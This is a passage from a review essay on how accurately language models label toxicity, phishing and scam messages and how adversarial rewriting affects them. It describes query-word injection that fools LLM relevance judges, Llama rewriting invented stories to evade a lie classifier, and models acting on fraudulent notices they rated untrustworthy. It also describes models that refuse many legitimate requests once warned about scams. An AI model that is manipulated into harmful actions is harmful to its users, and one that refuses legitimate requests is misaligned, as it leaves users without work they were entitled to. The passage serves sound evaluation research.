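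These additions corrected 34.8% of the original errors, including about half of those made with 60–70% confidence but only 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence. A three-step conversation that gave the model examples, then gave it the definition, and then asked it to reconsider corrected only 18.7% of errors overall and 8.5% of the confident ones. The definition alone raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%, because it also turned some correct labels into wrong ones.

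The researchers also asked each model to explain what makes content toxic, and measured how closely the answer resembled each dataset's definition, which they called definition familiarity. Within a given dataset, models whose explanation was closer to the definition tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.41). This suggests that a model partly applies the concept it learned in training, regardless of the guideline. Models also didn't become less confident when given a definition from the wrong dataset. Their average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so a researcher could not have used it to notice the mistake. The study did not test scams, but a model that has learned to identify scams as urgent messages with links might likewise keep labelling friendly opening messages as harmless, even when the guideline includes them as scams.

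An "error" in this experiment is only a disagreement with the reference label. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) separate model errors from unclear codebook rules and faulty labels, which an F1 score does not distinguish. One codebook they examined covers politicians' statements after European summits. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa. Other people who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original coders evidently used some rules that the codebook did not state, so an LLM could not learn them from it. When Tai and Li rewrote the unclear passages, Llama 3.3 70B made fewer of the targeted errors on held-out texts. Some of the persistent errors that Casanova and colleagues counted may therefore be cases where the model was right or the definition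 was incomplete, though their study does not show how many.

### Models and people on harmful posts

The same doubt applies to comparisons between models and people. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had six models and 34 MTurk workers label whether posts about the 2024 US election contained conspiracy theories, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller model from each family.

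The models agreed with each other more than the workers agreed among themselves. For conspiracy theories, the average kappa was 0.75 between two models and 0.43 between two workers. For speculation, it was 0.58 and 0.21. But kappa between each model and the workers' majority vote was about 0.6 for conspiracy theories and only 0.26 to 0.37 for speculation. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models tested, matched the majority vote on speculation most closely.

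These results leave open whether the models were right. The low figures come from comparing the models' labels with a vote among crowd workers, and how often a worker saw speculation in a post varied with the worker's politics. The models agreed with one another, but they may have learned similar habits from similar data.

### Scores on phishing emails

LLMs score higher on phishing than on most of the tasks above. Lee (2025), in *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models*, tested four models on 4,904 phishing emails and 1,962 legitimate ones, giving them the subject line, sender, text and links. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, was 97.21% accurate. The rates below are calculated from Lee's counts of correct and incorrect labels.

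| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.3% | 99.6% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.3% | 99.2% | 38.7% |
| Mistral Large | 80.5% | 99.9% | 68.1% |

(Lee gives the accuracy of the last two models as 92.4% and 88.0%, but those numbers are their F1 scores.)

All four models caught at least 98% of the phishing, so the important differences are in the last column. Mistral Large missed only five phishing emails but flagged 1,337 of the 1,962 legitimate ones. Its accuracy was still 80.5% because 71.4% of the emails were phishing, which is also the accuracy an annotator would get by labelling every email "phishing". Even Llama 3.1 70B's false-positive rate would be a serious problem in an ordinary inbox. If 1% of emails were phishing, about five in six of its warnings would be false.

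Other studies report similar accuracy. Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025), in *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on five email collections and found F1 scores between 0.95 and 0.974. Its average accuracy was 96.6%, and its average precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of roughly 3%. They describe the task as "well-saturated", meaning there is little room for improvement. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails*, reported 97% accuracy for GPT-4o mini and 96% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, though on only 100 hand-picked emails. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 44%, and only 2% after the researchers added examples to the prompt. The researchers note that it sometimes failed to answer in the required format, so its score also reflects formatting errors.

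*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in these phishing studies, with Qwen 2.5 72B. The models had to label emails as phishing, spam or valid. The test set contained 3,300 real emails and 19,800 versions that an LLM had rewritten, though not to evade detection. Given only the subject and text, Gemini labelled 33 phishing emails as valid, while Qwen labelled 1,190 as valid. But Gemini also labelled 398 valid emails as phishing, compared with 29 for Qwen. Neither model separated spam from valid mail well, and both recognised less than 30% of the spam. That boundary is partly subjective, because people differ on which offers they find useful.

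Adding the sender, links and attachment names cut Gemini's missed phishing emails to 13 and its false alarms on valid mail to 215. Some improvement was expected, because information about the sender should lower the error floor. But the size of the improvement may be inflated. An LLM wrote most of these details and was instructed to give phishing emails only look-alike or invented domains, whereas real fraudsters sometimes write from hijacked accounts.

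### Why high scores can mislead

Many phishing benchmarks draw on the same few public collections. The Nazario corpus contains 11,527 phishing emails and no legitimate ones. The Enron corpus contains employee email from an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and SpamAssassin's collection dates from about 2003. *SOK* (2019), a review of phishing research, found that almost 70% of the papers it examined used old datasets. *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025) reports that dedicated phishing collections tend to cover a narrow range of tactics.

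Because these emails have been online for years, LLMs have probably read many of them in training. Eilertsen and colleagues saw direct signs of this when models sometimes recognised which dataset an email came from because it mentioned Enron or its products. The researchers removed such emails. Every legitimate email in that study came from Enron, so a model that recognised the source could label the email correctly without having memorised its label.

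Some benchmark text was in models' training data, but it is unclear how much this raises their scores. Nobody has shown that it accounts for much of the stronger models' high phishing scores. Toth and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 72B did much worse on 300 emails from private inboxes than on 3,000 from public collections, and they concluded that the public emails had been in its training data. But the private emails were also newer and included simulated attacks from companies' staff training, so they may have been harder for Qwen to classify. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well on both sets. Two other results also count against a large effect. In Ganiuly and Smaiyl's test, GPT-4 scored almost the same on a collection from 2025 (0.972) as on Nazario (0.974). In the toxicity experiments, Casanova and colleagues allowed for differences between datasets and found that models that could reproduce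 more of a dataset's text were no more accurate on it.

A second problem is that benchmarks often take their phishing and legitimate emails from different sources. *Catching the Phish* (2019) combined 10,000 legitimate emails from Enron with 9,962 phishing emails from Nazario, and built another test set from SpamAssassin and Nazario. *SecureNet* (2024) took much the same approach in a study of LLMs. An annotator can do well on such a test by separating office mail about gas contracts from messages about bank accounts. In practice, it is harder to tell a fake bank alert from a real one. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) makes this criticism of corpora that contain only one kind of email, because they provide no matched pairs.

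Lee's collection also has mismatched sources, but to a lesser degree. Before cleaning, about half of its phishing emails came from sources with no legitimate mail, and about 30% of its legitimate emails came from a source with no phishing. The weaker models' false-positive rates show that some models still had trouble with its legitimate emails. Mismatched sources plausibly raise LLMs' scores, but none of these studies measured the effect by running the same model on matched and unmatched emails.

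Repetition in the data is a weaker explanation for high scores. Phishing campaigns reuse templates, and if copies of a message are in both the training and test data, a trained classifier can score well by memorising them. *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (2024) describes this problem in social media datasets. An LLM that labels emails without fine-tuning has no such training set, although its pretraining data may include copies from the web. *SOK* also found little repeated text in the public corpora: about 91% of Nazario emails, and more than 97% of those from Enron and SpamAssassin, had less than 10% similarity in their text. Emails with different wording can still follow the same script, such as a locked account and a link to unlock it, and a model that has learned the script would recognise them all. No one has measured whether this inflates LLM scores.

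The effect of class balance on precision, by contrast, can be calculated without an experiment. Lee's 98.1% precision for Llama 3.1 70B applies only where about seven in ten emails are phishing, so the figures to take from a benchmark are recall and the false-positive rate, which don't depend on that proportion.

Finally, the emails were fixed before the test began, so their senders could not respond to the LLM's verdicts, though some had no doubt tried to get past the spam filters of their day. Ganiuly and Smaiyl did replace words with synonyms and alter punctuation, and GPT-4 gave about 91% of the changed emails the same label as before. But those changes were automatic, whereas a scammer would keep only the versions that worked, as the attackers did in Lowd and Meek's tests of spam filters.

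Errors in the reference labels can lower scores. Lee found emails labelled as phishing that asked for no personal information and showed no urgency, and suspected that some labels were wrong or that conversion to plain text had removed a malicious link. Toth and colleagues investigated an email labelled as phishing in Nazario that Gemini did not classify as phishing in any of its seven versions, and found that it was a genuine enquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

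### What the scores establish

The phishing results show that LLMs from several companies can recognise most ordinary phishing emails without task-specific training, in collections from the early 2000s and from 2025. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so those now in use probably do at least as well on the same emails. Models with nearly equal recall can also have very different false-positive rates. On Lee's emails, the gap between 4.7% and 68.1% is far too large to be due to chance.

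A poor score is more conclusive than a good one. A model that flags two thirds of legitimate emails under these conditions is unlikely to be usable in an inbox. But a model that flags 5% might do better or worse in practice, depending on how closely its users' mail resembles the test set.

The results also apply mainly to emails of a certain length. Lee kept only those with 500 to 2,000 characters, and Ganiuly and Smaiyl removed any with fewer than 15 tokens. The message asking Dana about tennis has 48 characters and about a dozen tokens, so both studies would have excluded it.

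## Experiments with messages rewritten to mislead

Benchmark emails differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why a model mislabels one of them. In a rewriting experiment, an annotator labels two versions of the same message. The difficulty is changing the wording without changing the purpose, but if the rewrite does this, a consistent difference in the labels must come from the wording.

### Scam messages that GPT-4 rewrote

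Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities*, compared how three models labelled original and rewritten scams. They collected 530 scam messages and 544 genuine ones from public datasets and a scam-warning website, and labelled them by hand. They then had GPT-4 produce 126 rewritten scams, instructing it to remove common warning signs, such as demands for payment, and to use a neutral tone while keeping the core content. The three models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, all small or ageing when the paper appeared in December 2024.

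The table below shows the results with few-shot prompts. Chang and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, so the rates given here are approximate. They assume that exactly half the messages in each test were genuine, because the paper's other figures fit a share of about half.

| Model | Scams tested | Scam examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
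| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Original | Original | 87% | 82% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Rewritten | Original | 79% | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Rewritten | Rewritten | 83% | 77% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Original | Original | 69% | 85% | 47% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Rewritten | Original | 68% | 72% | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Rewritten | Rewritten | 70% | 82% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | Original | 69% | 85% | 47% |
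| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewritten | Original | 62% | 70% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewritten | Rewritten | 59% | 73% | 55% |

All three models missed more of the rewritten scams than of the originals. With original scams as the examples, recall fell by 15 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama and by 13 for Claude. If the tests used all 126 rewrites, drops that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

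Accuracy is a less reliable measure. Claude's accuracy fell by only one point because it also flagged fewer genuine messages in the second test. The same model with the same prompt should label the same genuine messages similarly, so the two tests probably contained different sets of them.

Claude and Llama were poor annotators even before the scams were rewritten, since they flagged nearly half of the genuine messages. They did worse without examples in the prompt. In that setting, Claude caught 97% of the original scams, but its accuracy of 53% implies that it also flagged about nine in ten genuine messages. Chang and colleagues don't report how the models did on the rewritten messages without examples.

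Using rewritten scams as the examples had mixed effects. GPT-3.5 Turbo regained 10 of the 15 points of recall it had lost, and Claude regained 10 of 13. Llama's recall rose by only three points, and its accuracy fell because it flagged more genuine messages. The scores by type of scam contradict Chang and colleagues' claim that these examples partly restored performance in all three models. On rewritten finance scams, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 79% to 87%, while Llama's fell from 81% to 68%. On rewritten romance scams, Claude's accuracy fell from 70% to 62% and Llama's from 73% to 62%. The scores by type call for some caution because they are hard to reconcile with the overall scores. On original scams, for example, Llama scored at least 80% for every type listed but 69% overall.

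### Is a rewritten scam still a scam?

Whether the lower recall shows a weakness in the models depends on how much evidence of a scam GPT-4 left in the messages. One original advertises jobs at Chevron, the oil company, but gives an address for CVs on a different domain. The rewrite describes a ten-week paid internship for software engineers, with mentoring and training, and asks students to reply with a CV. It mentions neither Chevron nor the suspicious address. A careful reader might wonder why the recruiter names no company, but would find nothing clearly false, and an honest recruiter could have sent much the same message.

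Another original message offers business loans at 2% interest. The rewrite makes the offer more believable by giving a range of rates, and it places the lender in New York. But the supposed financing group still uses a free email account and WhatsApp, so a careful reader would have good reason to distrust it. Chang and colleagues do not say how many of the 126 rewrites kept such clues, nor do they report human accuracy on the rewrites.

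A fairly small number of messages like the internship advert could explain the drop in recall. At 82% recall, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have caught about 103 of 126 scams, and at 67% it would have caught about 84. If the model missed 23 of the rewrites because they had lost every sign of a scam, that would account for the whole difference, since it would have caught about 19 of those 23 in their original form. Such errors would belong to the error floor, and a better model could avoid them only by flagging honest recruiters too.

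The reference labels for the rewritten messages are also less certain than those for real messages. Each rewrite kept the label of its original, and because nobody sent the rewrites to victims, there was no sender whose intentions could confirm that label.

The partial recovery with rewritten examples has more than one possible explanation. The rewrites may still have contained evidence of fraud, which the examples helped the models detect. But GPT-4 wrote every rewrite and presumably none of the genuine messages, so the models may have picked up on GPT-4's style instead. The genuine messages may also have been easy to tell apart from the scams. Chang and colleagues' example of a genuine recruitment message is a short note asking someone to confirm a meeting. If most of the genuine messages were like that, an annotator that called every job advert a scam would do well.

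A better experiment would include genuine job adverts rewritten in the same way as the scams. People would label the mixed set without knowing which messages were scams. If they could still tell the two apart, the models' extra errors would be real failures.

Toth and colleagues had an LLM reword genuine, phishing and spam emails, with instructions to preserve each email's intent. Qwen 2.5 72B was less accurate on the reworded emails than on the originals, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was as accurate or up to two points more accurate.

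When given only the subject and text, Qwen also labelled 43 phishing emails as valid in all seven versions (the original and six rewordings). Those errors probably came from the emails' content, since rewording never corrected them. For the older models that Chang and colleagues tested, it is unclear how much recall was lost because of the new phrasing and how much because of the missing warning signs.

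### Query words and relevance labels

An experiment on search results avoids the problem of uncertain reference labels. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) had nine models rate how well 4,222 passages answered search queries, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Judges at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already rated the passages. The models included GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B.

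By the usual measures, the best models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, agreed with the judges about as closely as human judges had agreed with each other in earlier studies. But most models labeled too many passages relevant. The judges put 33% of the passages in the top two grades, while GPT-4 with the simplest prompt put 53% there. The passages it wrongly labeled relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly labeled irrelevant.

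That difference suggested that the models were partly matching words, so the researchers tested for this. They made passages of 100 random English words, all of which GPT-4 rated 0, and then inserted the query at a random point in each. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 rated 30% of the altered passages above 0 and about 26% perfectly relevant, the grade for passages that contain the exact answer. Two longer prompts reduced the share above 0 to 17% and 11%. GPT-4o made no such errors with any of the prompts.

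The correct label is clear here, because adding a question to a string of random words does not answer it, so the inserted words must have caused the error. The result of a second test is less clear. The researchers added queries to real passages that both the judges and the model had rated irrelevant, and GPT-4 with the simplest prompt raised its rating for 32% of them. Most rose only to 1, which means that the passage seems related to the query but does not answer it, and this is arguably true of a passage that contains the query.

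Models that agreed more closely with the judges tended to be misled less by the words in the messages. The correlation between agreement and the size of the errors was −0.68, so agreement accounted for less than half of the variation in the errors. A researcher who checked only agreement could have chosen GPT-4 with the simplest prompt without noticing that the words misled it.

Later experiments found effects of different sizes. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) reports that inserting queries and keywords had little or no effect on two LLM judges, but inserting other sentences often misled them. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues tested two newer open-weight models in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026). Inserting the query raised the share of passages rated too highly from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B.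 The weakness evidently depends on the model and the kind of text inserted, and it did not disappear with the models of 2024.

None of these three studies tested scam labels, but *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence closer to scams. The researchers added recognisable scam cues to false notices without changing the claim or the requested action, and the models' credibility ratings fell. The cues therefore affect such ratings on their own, so removing them would plausibly raise the ratings.

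Alaofi and colleagues point out that matching words influence human judges too, but they did not show people the altered passages. Most people would presumably notice that a passage was just random words. It is less clear how well they would judge the real passages with a query added.

### Lies that pass as truths

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) used an LLM, Llama 3.3 70B, to try to mislead the annotator, ModernBERT, a small language model they had trained to tell true personal stories from invented ones. Because the LLM was the attacker, the results do not show how well an LLM labels lies.

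The stories came from a collection in which some people described memorable events from their own lives and others invented stories from summaries of those events. The classifier was 78% accurate on stories it had not seen before. Each attacker, a person or Llama, had to rewrite one story so that the classifier changed its label. The rewrite had to keep the story's meaning, read naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. Attackers had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each one.

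After exclusions, the researchers had 501 rewriting sequences, 223 by people and 278 by Llama.

| Attacker | Lies that passed as truths | Truths that passed as lies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |

Llama was far better than people at rewriting lies to pass as truth, but it almost never made a true statement look like a lie. Only the first skill matters to a scammer, who has no need to make honest messages look fraudulent.

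AUC, a common summary measure, reflected only part of the damage. It is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen truth a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie. AUC was 0.86 before any rewriting, 0.77 after Llama's rewrites and 0.59 after people's. People's rewrites lowered AUC more, but after Llama's rewrites the classifier caught only 9% of the lies. Llama's rewrites raised nearly all the lies above the cut-off but did not lower the truths' scores much, so most truths still scored higher than most lies.

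To check whether the rewrites had kept their meaning, the researchers recruited 349 other people. Each read three-sentence summaries of the original stories, each paired with either the original or a rewrite, and rated from 1 to 5 how realistically the text followed from the summary. Originals averaged 3.56, Llama's rewrites 3.66 and people's rewrites 3.15. The researchers kept all of Llama's rewrites but removed the 70 lowest-rated human ones, after which there was no longer strong evidence that the ratings of human rewrites and originals differed.

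Llama's rewrites evidently did not succeed by changing the story. The check is coarse, though, because a rewrite could change a detail that the summary leaves out and still get a high rating. The reference labels are still more reliable than those for the rewritten scams, because a story's truth depends on whether the events happened to the person who first told it, regardless of wording.

The researchers also had Llama paraphrase the same stories without mentioning lies or a classifier. These paraphrases got 35.4% of the lies past the classifier, compared with 53.8% for Llama's first deliberate attempts to mislead it. So about two thirds of Llama's initial success may have come from replacing a person's prose with its own. If a detector treats that kind of prose as a sign of honesty, someone who uses an LLM only to correct their English could get past it by accident.

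The style may also explain why Llama failed in the other direction. People added or removed signs of lying depending on the goal, but Llama made much the same changes either way, and the classifier associated those changes with truth. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that Llama lacks a good statistical model of how lies are written, possibly because its developers trained it to be honest. The experiment used only one classifier, so it is hard to tell whether this explanation is right or the result comes from a quirk of that classifier.

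Other features of the design limit how far the 90.6% applies. The researchers used only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. Stories chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely after any change, which would have helped every attacker a little. More importantly, the classifier was only 51% to 59% accurate on four other collections of lies and truths, where guessing would give about 50%. It had learned features of this collection rather than general signs of lying. An LLM annotator that could consider how plausible a message's claims are might be harder to mislead in this way, but the experiment did not test one.

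### Would the model accept the offer?

Two other benchmarks put the model in the position of the scammer's target and record what it decides. In *Can LLMs be Scammed?*, Sehwag, Patel and colleagues (2024) wrote 37 short scenarios based on news reports about investment, shopping, rental and other scams. In one, the reader finds two concert tickets on the classifieds site Craigslist for $1,200, payable through a money-transfer app. The model must answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether it would buy the tickets, and then explain its answer.

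Each scenario also came in ten altered versions, for a total of 407. Four of the altered versions gave the reader a background, such as financial expertise or recent experience of reading about scams. In the other six, GPT-4 added a persuasion technique, such as making the seller likeable or implying that many other people had bought from them. The table shows how often the models said yes, leaving out replies with no usable answer.

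| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic scenario | 22% | 9% | 3% |
| Likeable seller | 27% | 26% | 21% |
| Evidence of other buyers | 24% | 21% | 6% |
| Reader especially vulnerable to the scam | 9% | 19% | 7% |
| Reader aware of scams | 3% | 3% | 0% |

These percentages are based on only 37 scenarios, so they represent very few answers. GPT-3.5's rise from 22% to 27% is a difference of two scenarios, and GPT-4's from 9% to 26% is about six. Llama 2 gave no usable answer to 81% of the scenarios with a scam-aware reader, so its 0% is based on about seven replies. The version with a vulnerable reader made GPT-4 more likely to accept but GPT-3.5 less likely, so it is hard to draw a general conclusion about its effect.

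The added persuasion can also include new evidence. In the ticket scenario, one version includes screenshots of praise from earlier buyers and photographs of the seller at concerts. A fraudster could fake all of this, but honest sellers have such evidence more often, so a sensible buyer would become somewhat more willing to pay. The right response depends on how much the evidence should sway the buyer, but the benchmark treats every yes as a failure.

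Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a larger benchmark, *Fraud-R1*, from 146 real fraud cases. They used the model DeepSeek-R1 to generate 2,141 fraudulent messages, emails and job posts from these cases. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote three further versions of each, adding first credibility, then urgency, then emotional appeal. This gave 8,564 texts, half in English and half in Chinese.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models in two roles, as an assistant giving advice and as the person who had received the message. A model passed if it recognised the fraud and failed if it went along with the message. If it asked for more information, it received the next version, and it failed if it was still undecided after four rounds. GPT-4o mini judged the replies.

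Overall success ranged from 38.9% for GLM-3-turbo to 92.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4o at 75.3%. For fake job posts, success depended heavily on the model's role. Llama 3.1 405B recognised 85.7% of them as an assistant but only 0.7% when it played the job seeker, a role in which 11 of the 15 models scored below 2%. Both roles used the same posts, so the difference must come from the instructions or the way the judge scored the replies.

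The scoring may well have contributed. GPT-4o mini was told to count a reply as a success if it named a type of fraud or used a word such as "suspicious" or "risk", and an adviser uses such words more readily than someone playing an eager applicant. On samples of 50 replies in each language, GPT-4o mini's verdicts matched those of human labellers for 76% of the English replies and 70% of the Chinese ones, so small differences between models scored this way may not be meaningful.

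Some of the supposed frauds also show little sign of fraud, although the researchers removed the texts they found ambiguous. One message offers customers of JD, a Chinese online retailer, a new repayment plan. It tells them to activate the plan in JD's app or on its official website, and says that JD never asks for passwords in unsolicited calls. Following those steps would take a customer to the real app. GPT-4o at first planned to check the offer there. After the second version added claims of official approval, it planned to activate the offer, which counted as a failure. The message is labeled a fraud because DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to write one, so the label has the same weakness as those of GPT-4's rewritten scams.

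Neither benchmark includes genuine offers, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on both. The better results with a scam-aware reader may just reflect more refusals. Kanaan and colleagues paired each of their 196 false notices with a legitimate counterpart, so their test shows whether a model also refuses more legitimate requests. With a simple warning in the prompt, the share of false notices that Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of legitimate requests it carried out also fell, from 89% to 48%.

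The same experiment shows why a model's decision to act on a message is poor evidence of how it would label that message. Five models first rated how credible each notice was and then received a user's request to act on it, using simulated tools for payments and messages. They still carried out the harmful action for between 27% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and 99% (Qwen3-14B) of the notices they had rated as untrustworthy. A model can therefore label a message correctly and still act on it, particularly when a user has told it to. A model may also turn down a deceptive offer without recognizing the deception, only because it has no money to spend. Sehwag and colleagues received some replies citing a lack of money and counted them as missing.

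### From cause to frequency

A rewriting experiment can show what caused a change in the labels only if nothing else changed. The test with random words comes closest to meeting this condition, because the passages were the same before and after and the correct label was certain. Pfründer and colleagues included a control for plain rewording, so they could separate its effect from that of trying to mislead. Chang and colleagues had no such control, and they changed the tone, content and warning signs together. Their results show that GPT-4's rewriting as a whole lowered recall, but not which change did so. *Fraud-R1* cannot isolate the effect of urgency or emotional appeal either, because a model was given those versions only if it had failed to decide in the earlier rounds.

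Even a perfect experiment would not show how often LLM annotators miss scams in practice. Suppose that a share *q* of incoming scams resemble the rewrites and the rest resemble the originals. If *R*₁ is recall on the originals and *R*₂ is recall on the rewrites, then

overall recall = (1 − *q*)*R*₁ + *qR*₂.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall was 82% on the original scams and 67% on the rewrites. Its overall recall would be 80.5% if a tenth of scams were like the rewrites and 74.5% if half were. The experiment can't be used to estimate *q*, the share of scams that are like the rewrites, because the researchers chose how many scams to rewrite.

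*R*₂ would also change outside the laboratory. GPT-4 rewrote the scams without feedback from the annotators, but a scammer might have that feedback. In the lie experiment, Llama's success rate rose from 53.8% on the first attempt to 90.6% with feedback and up to ten attempts. On the other hand, a scammer whose message doesn't demand payment has to get the money later, and some targets will lose interest before then. None of the experiments measured whether anyone would reply to the rewritten messages.

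The results also depend on the models tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B were well behind the best models even in 2024. The newest models in these studies, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, were not tested on scams rewritten to get past them. Better models may well have a higher *R*₂, as GPT-4o's resistance to inserted queries suggests, but *q* depends on scammers and can be estimated only from messages that people have actually received.

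## Tests on scam messages that people received

Messages that people actually received contain the mix of plain and adapted scams in circulation at the time, so measuring recall on them does not require guessing how many scams resemble a researcher's rewrites. However, nobody knows for certain who sent these messages. Researchers have to infer the reference labels from the text or from where they found it, and either method can distort the scores. The collections also differ from an ordinary inbox because people mostly post messages that seem suspicious. Scams that fooled them completely are therefore missing, as are most of the genuine messages that nobody would question.

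### Messages that experts could not settle

Topcuoglu and colleagues collected their 2,742 messages from three sources. They took 1,270 from Reddit's r/Scams forum, where users had asked between January and April 2024 whether something was a scam. They found another 615 through Google Images searches such as "romance scam messages", and crowd workers submitted screenshots of the other 857 as legitimate messages. Software converted the images to text, and annotators labelled 1,295 messages "Scam", 645 "Clean" and 802 "Uncertain".

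Nine models from 2024 or earlier then labelled the messages. The main prompt was zero-shot and listed the three labels without defining them. The table shows how six of the models did with this prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall, "Scam" | Recall, "Clean" | Recall, "Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 64% | 92% | 58% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 88% | 33% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 92% | 43% | 26% |
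| GPT-4 Turbo | 57% | 83% | 11% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 99% | 2% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 59% | 12% | 57% |

Llama 3 8B's precision and recall imply that it labelled about 96% of the messages "Scam". Labelling every message "Scam" would have given 47% accuracy.

OpenAI's o1, which the paper calls ChatGPT 4o1, did best, with 64% accuracy. About 620 of its roughly 990 errors were verdicts on messages that the experts had marked "Uncertain" because they lacked the outside facts to decide. For these messages, the answer "Scam" counted as an error even if the message was a scam. On the other 1,940 messages, o1 was right 81% of the time.

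The threshold for labeling a message "Uncertain" is also partly a convention. The main prompt gave no guidance on it, but the chain-of-thought prompt, which asked for arguments on both sides, did. With the chain-of-thought prompt, Mistral 7B marked roughly nine in ten messages "Uncertain", and its accuracy fell from 47% to 35%.

The errors on clean messages are harder to excuse. o1 failed to recognise 42% of the clean messages as clean. That figure includes some it marked "Uncertain", so its false-positive rate was lower. The Reddit posts may have contributed, because they usually included the user's account of what had happened, and a genuine message looks more suspicious next to a worried question. But only 118 of the 645 clean messages came from Reddit. Even if o1 misjudged all of those, it must have failed on about 29% of the rest.

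### Prompts, examples and link checks

Changing the prompt mostly helped the weaker models. Adding a list of 12 common warning signs raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 50% to 57% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 57% to 63%, but slightly lowered GPT-4o's and o1's. Asking for arguments on both sides raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 61% to 63% but lowered o1's from 64% to 62%.

Some of these gains came from labelling fewer messages "Uncertain". With the list of signs, GPT-4 Turbo recognised 57% of clean messages instead of 11% and caught more scams, but its recall on "Uncertain" messages fell from 53% to 21%. For a platform that sends doubtful messages to human reviewers, that drop could outweigh the gain in accuracy.

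Llama 3.1 70B got the highest score in the study, 65.3%, with ten worked examples in the prompt. o1 scored about one point lower without any examples, which is too small a difference to rank the two models. More examples did not always help, and Llama 3.2 11B did best with one. The researchers also combined the models' answers in every possible grouping, but no combination beat the best single model. Changing the temperature made almost no difference.

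Adding information about links to the prompt made GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo miss many more scams. The researchers expanded shortened links, treated the 10,000 most popular websites as probably safe, and looked up the rest on ScamAdviser, which rates how trustworthy websites are. They put the verdicts in the prompt and told the model to answer "Scam" if any link was unsafe. GPT-4o's recall on scams fell from 88% to 49%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 83% to 10%. Llama 3.1 70B gained about one point of accuracy, but other prompts helped it more.

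The models probably took the absence of a bad verdict as a sign that the message was safe. That would be a mistake, because link checkers have no information about many scam links. Lu and colleagues looked up 31,288 links from reported scams on VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of more than 70 antivirus engines. VirusTotal had never analysed 22,344 of them. Of the 8,944 it had analysed, 64% had never been flagged by any engine. Coverage was worst for new scams, with 90% of the links from 2025 never analysed. VirusTotal is not ScamAdviser, but any service that depends on earlier reports will have trouble with a link that a scammer has just set up.

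### Fine-tuned models on unfamiliar messages

Fine-tuning also improved the small models. With 400 training examples per label, Mistral 7B reached 54% and Llama 3.1 8B reached 55%. The much smaller BERT reached 59%. These scores come from only 300 test messages, 100 for each label, so they are not directly comparable with the scores on the full collection, where nearly half the messages were scams.

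A security company then ran BERT and Llama 3.1 70B on 59,991 samples of its own. BERT's accuracy fell to 39%, while Llama, which was not fine-tuned, scored 60%, almost the same as before. About 52% of the samples were scams, so an annotator that always answered "Scam" would have beaten BERT and scored only about eight points below Llama.

Topcuoglu and colleagues conclude that LLMs generalise better because of what they learned in pretraining. This is plausible, since Llama had learned nothing specific to the first collection that could mislead it on the second. But 1,200 examples is very little training for BERT, so the comparison may understate what a small classifier can do. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best classifiers of text-message spam catch more than 99% of it in controlled tests, with false-positive rates below 1%. These classifiers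 often do worse in use, because spam changes and some senders deliberately evade them. A classifier trained for the task can evidently do very well as long as the messages stay close to its training data, and an LLM seems to depend less on that similarity.

### Scam exchanges from Reddit

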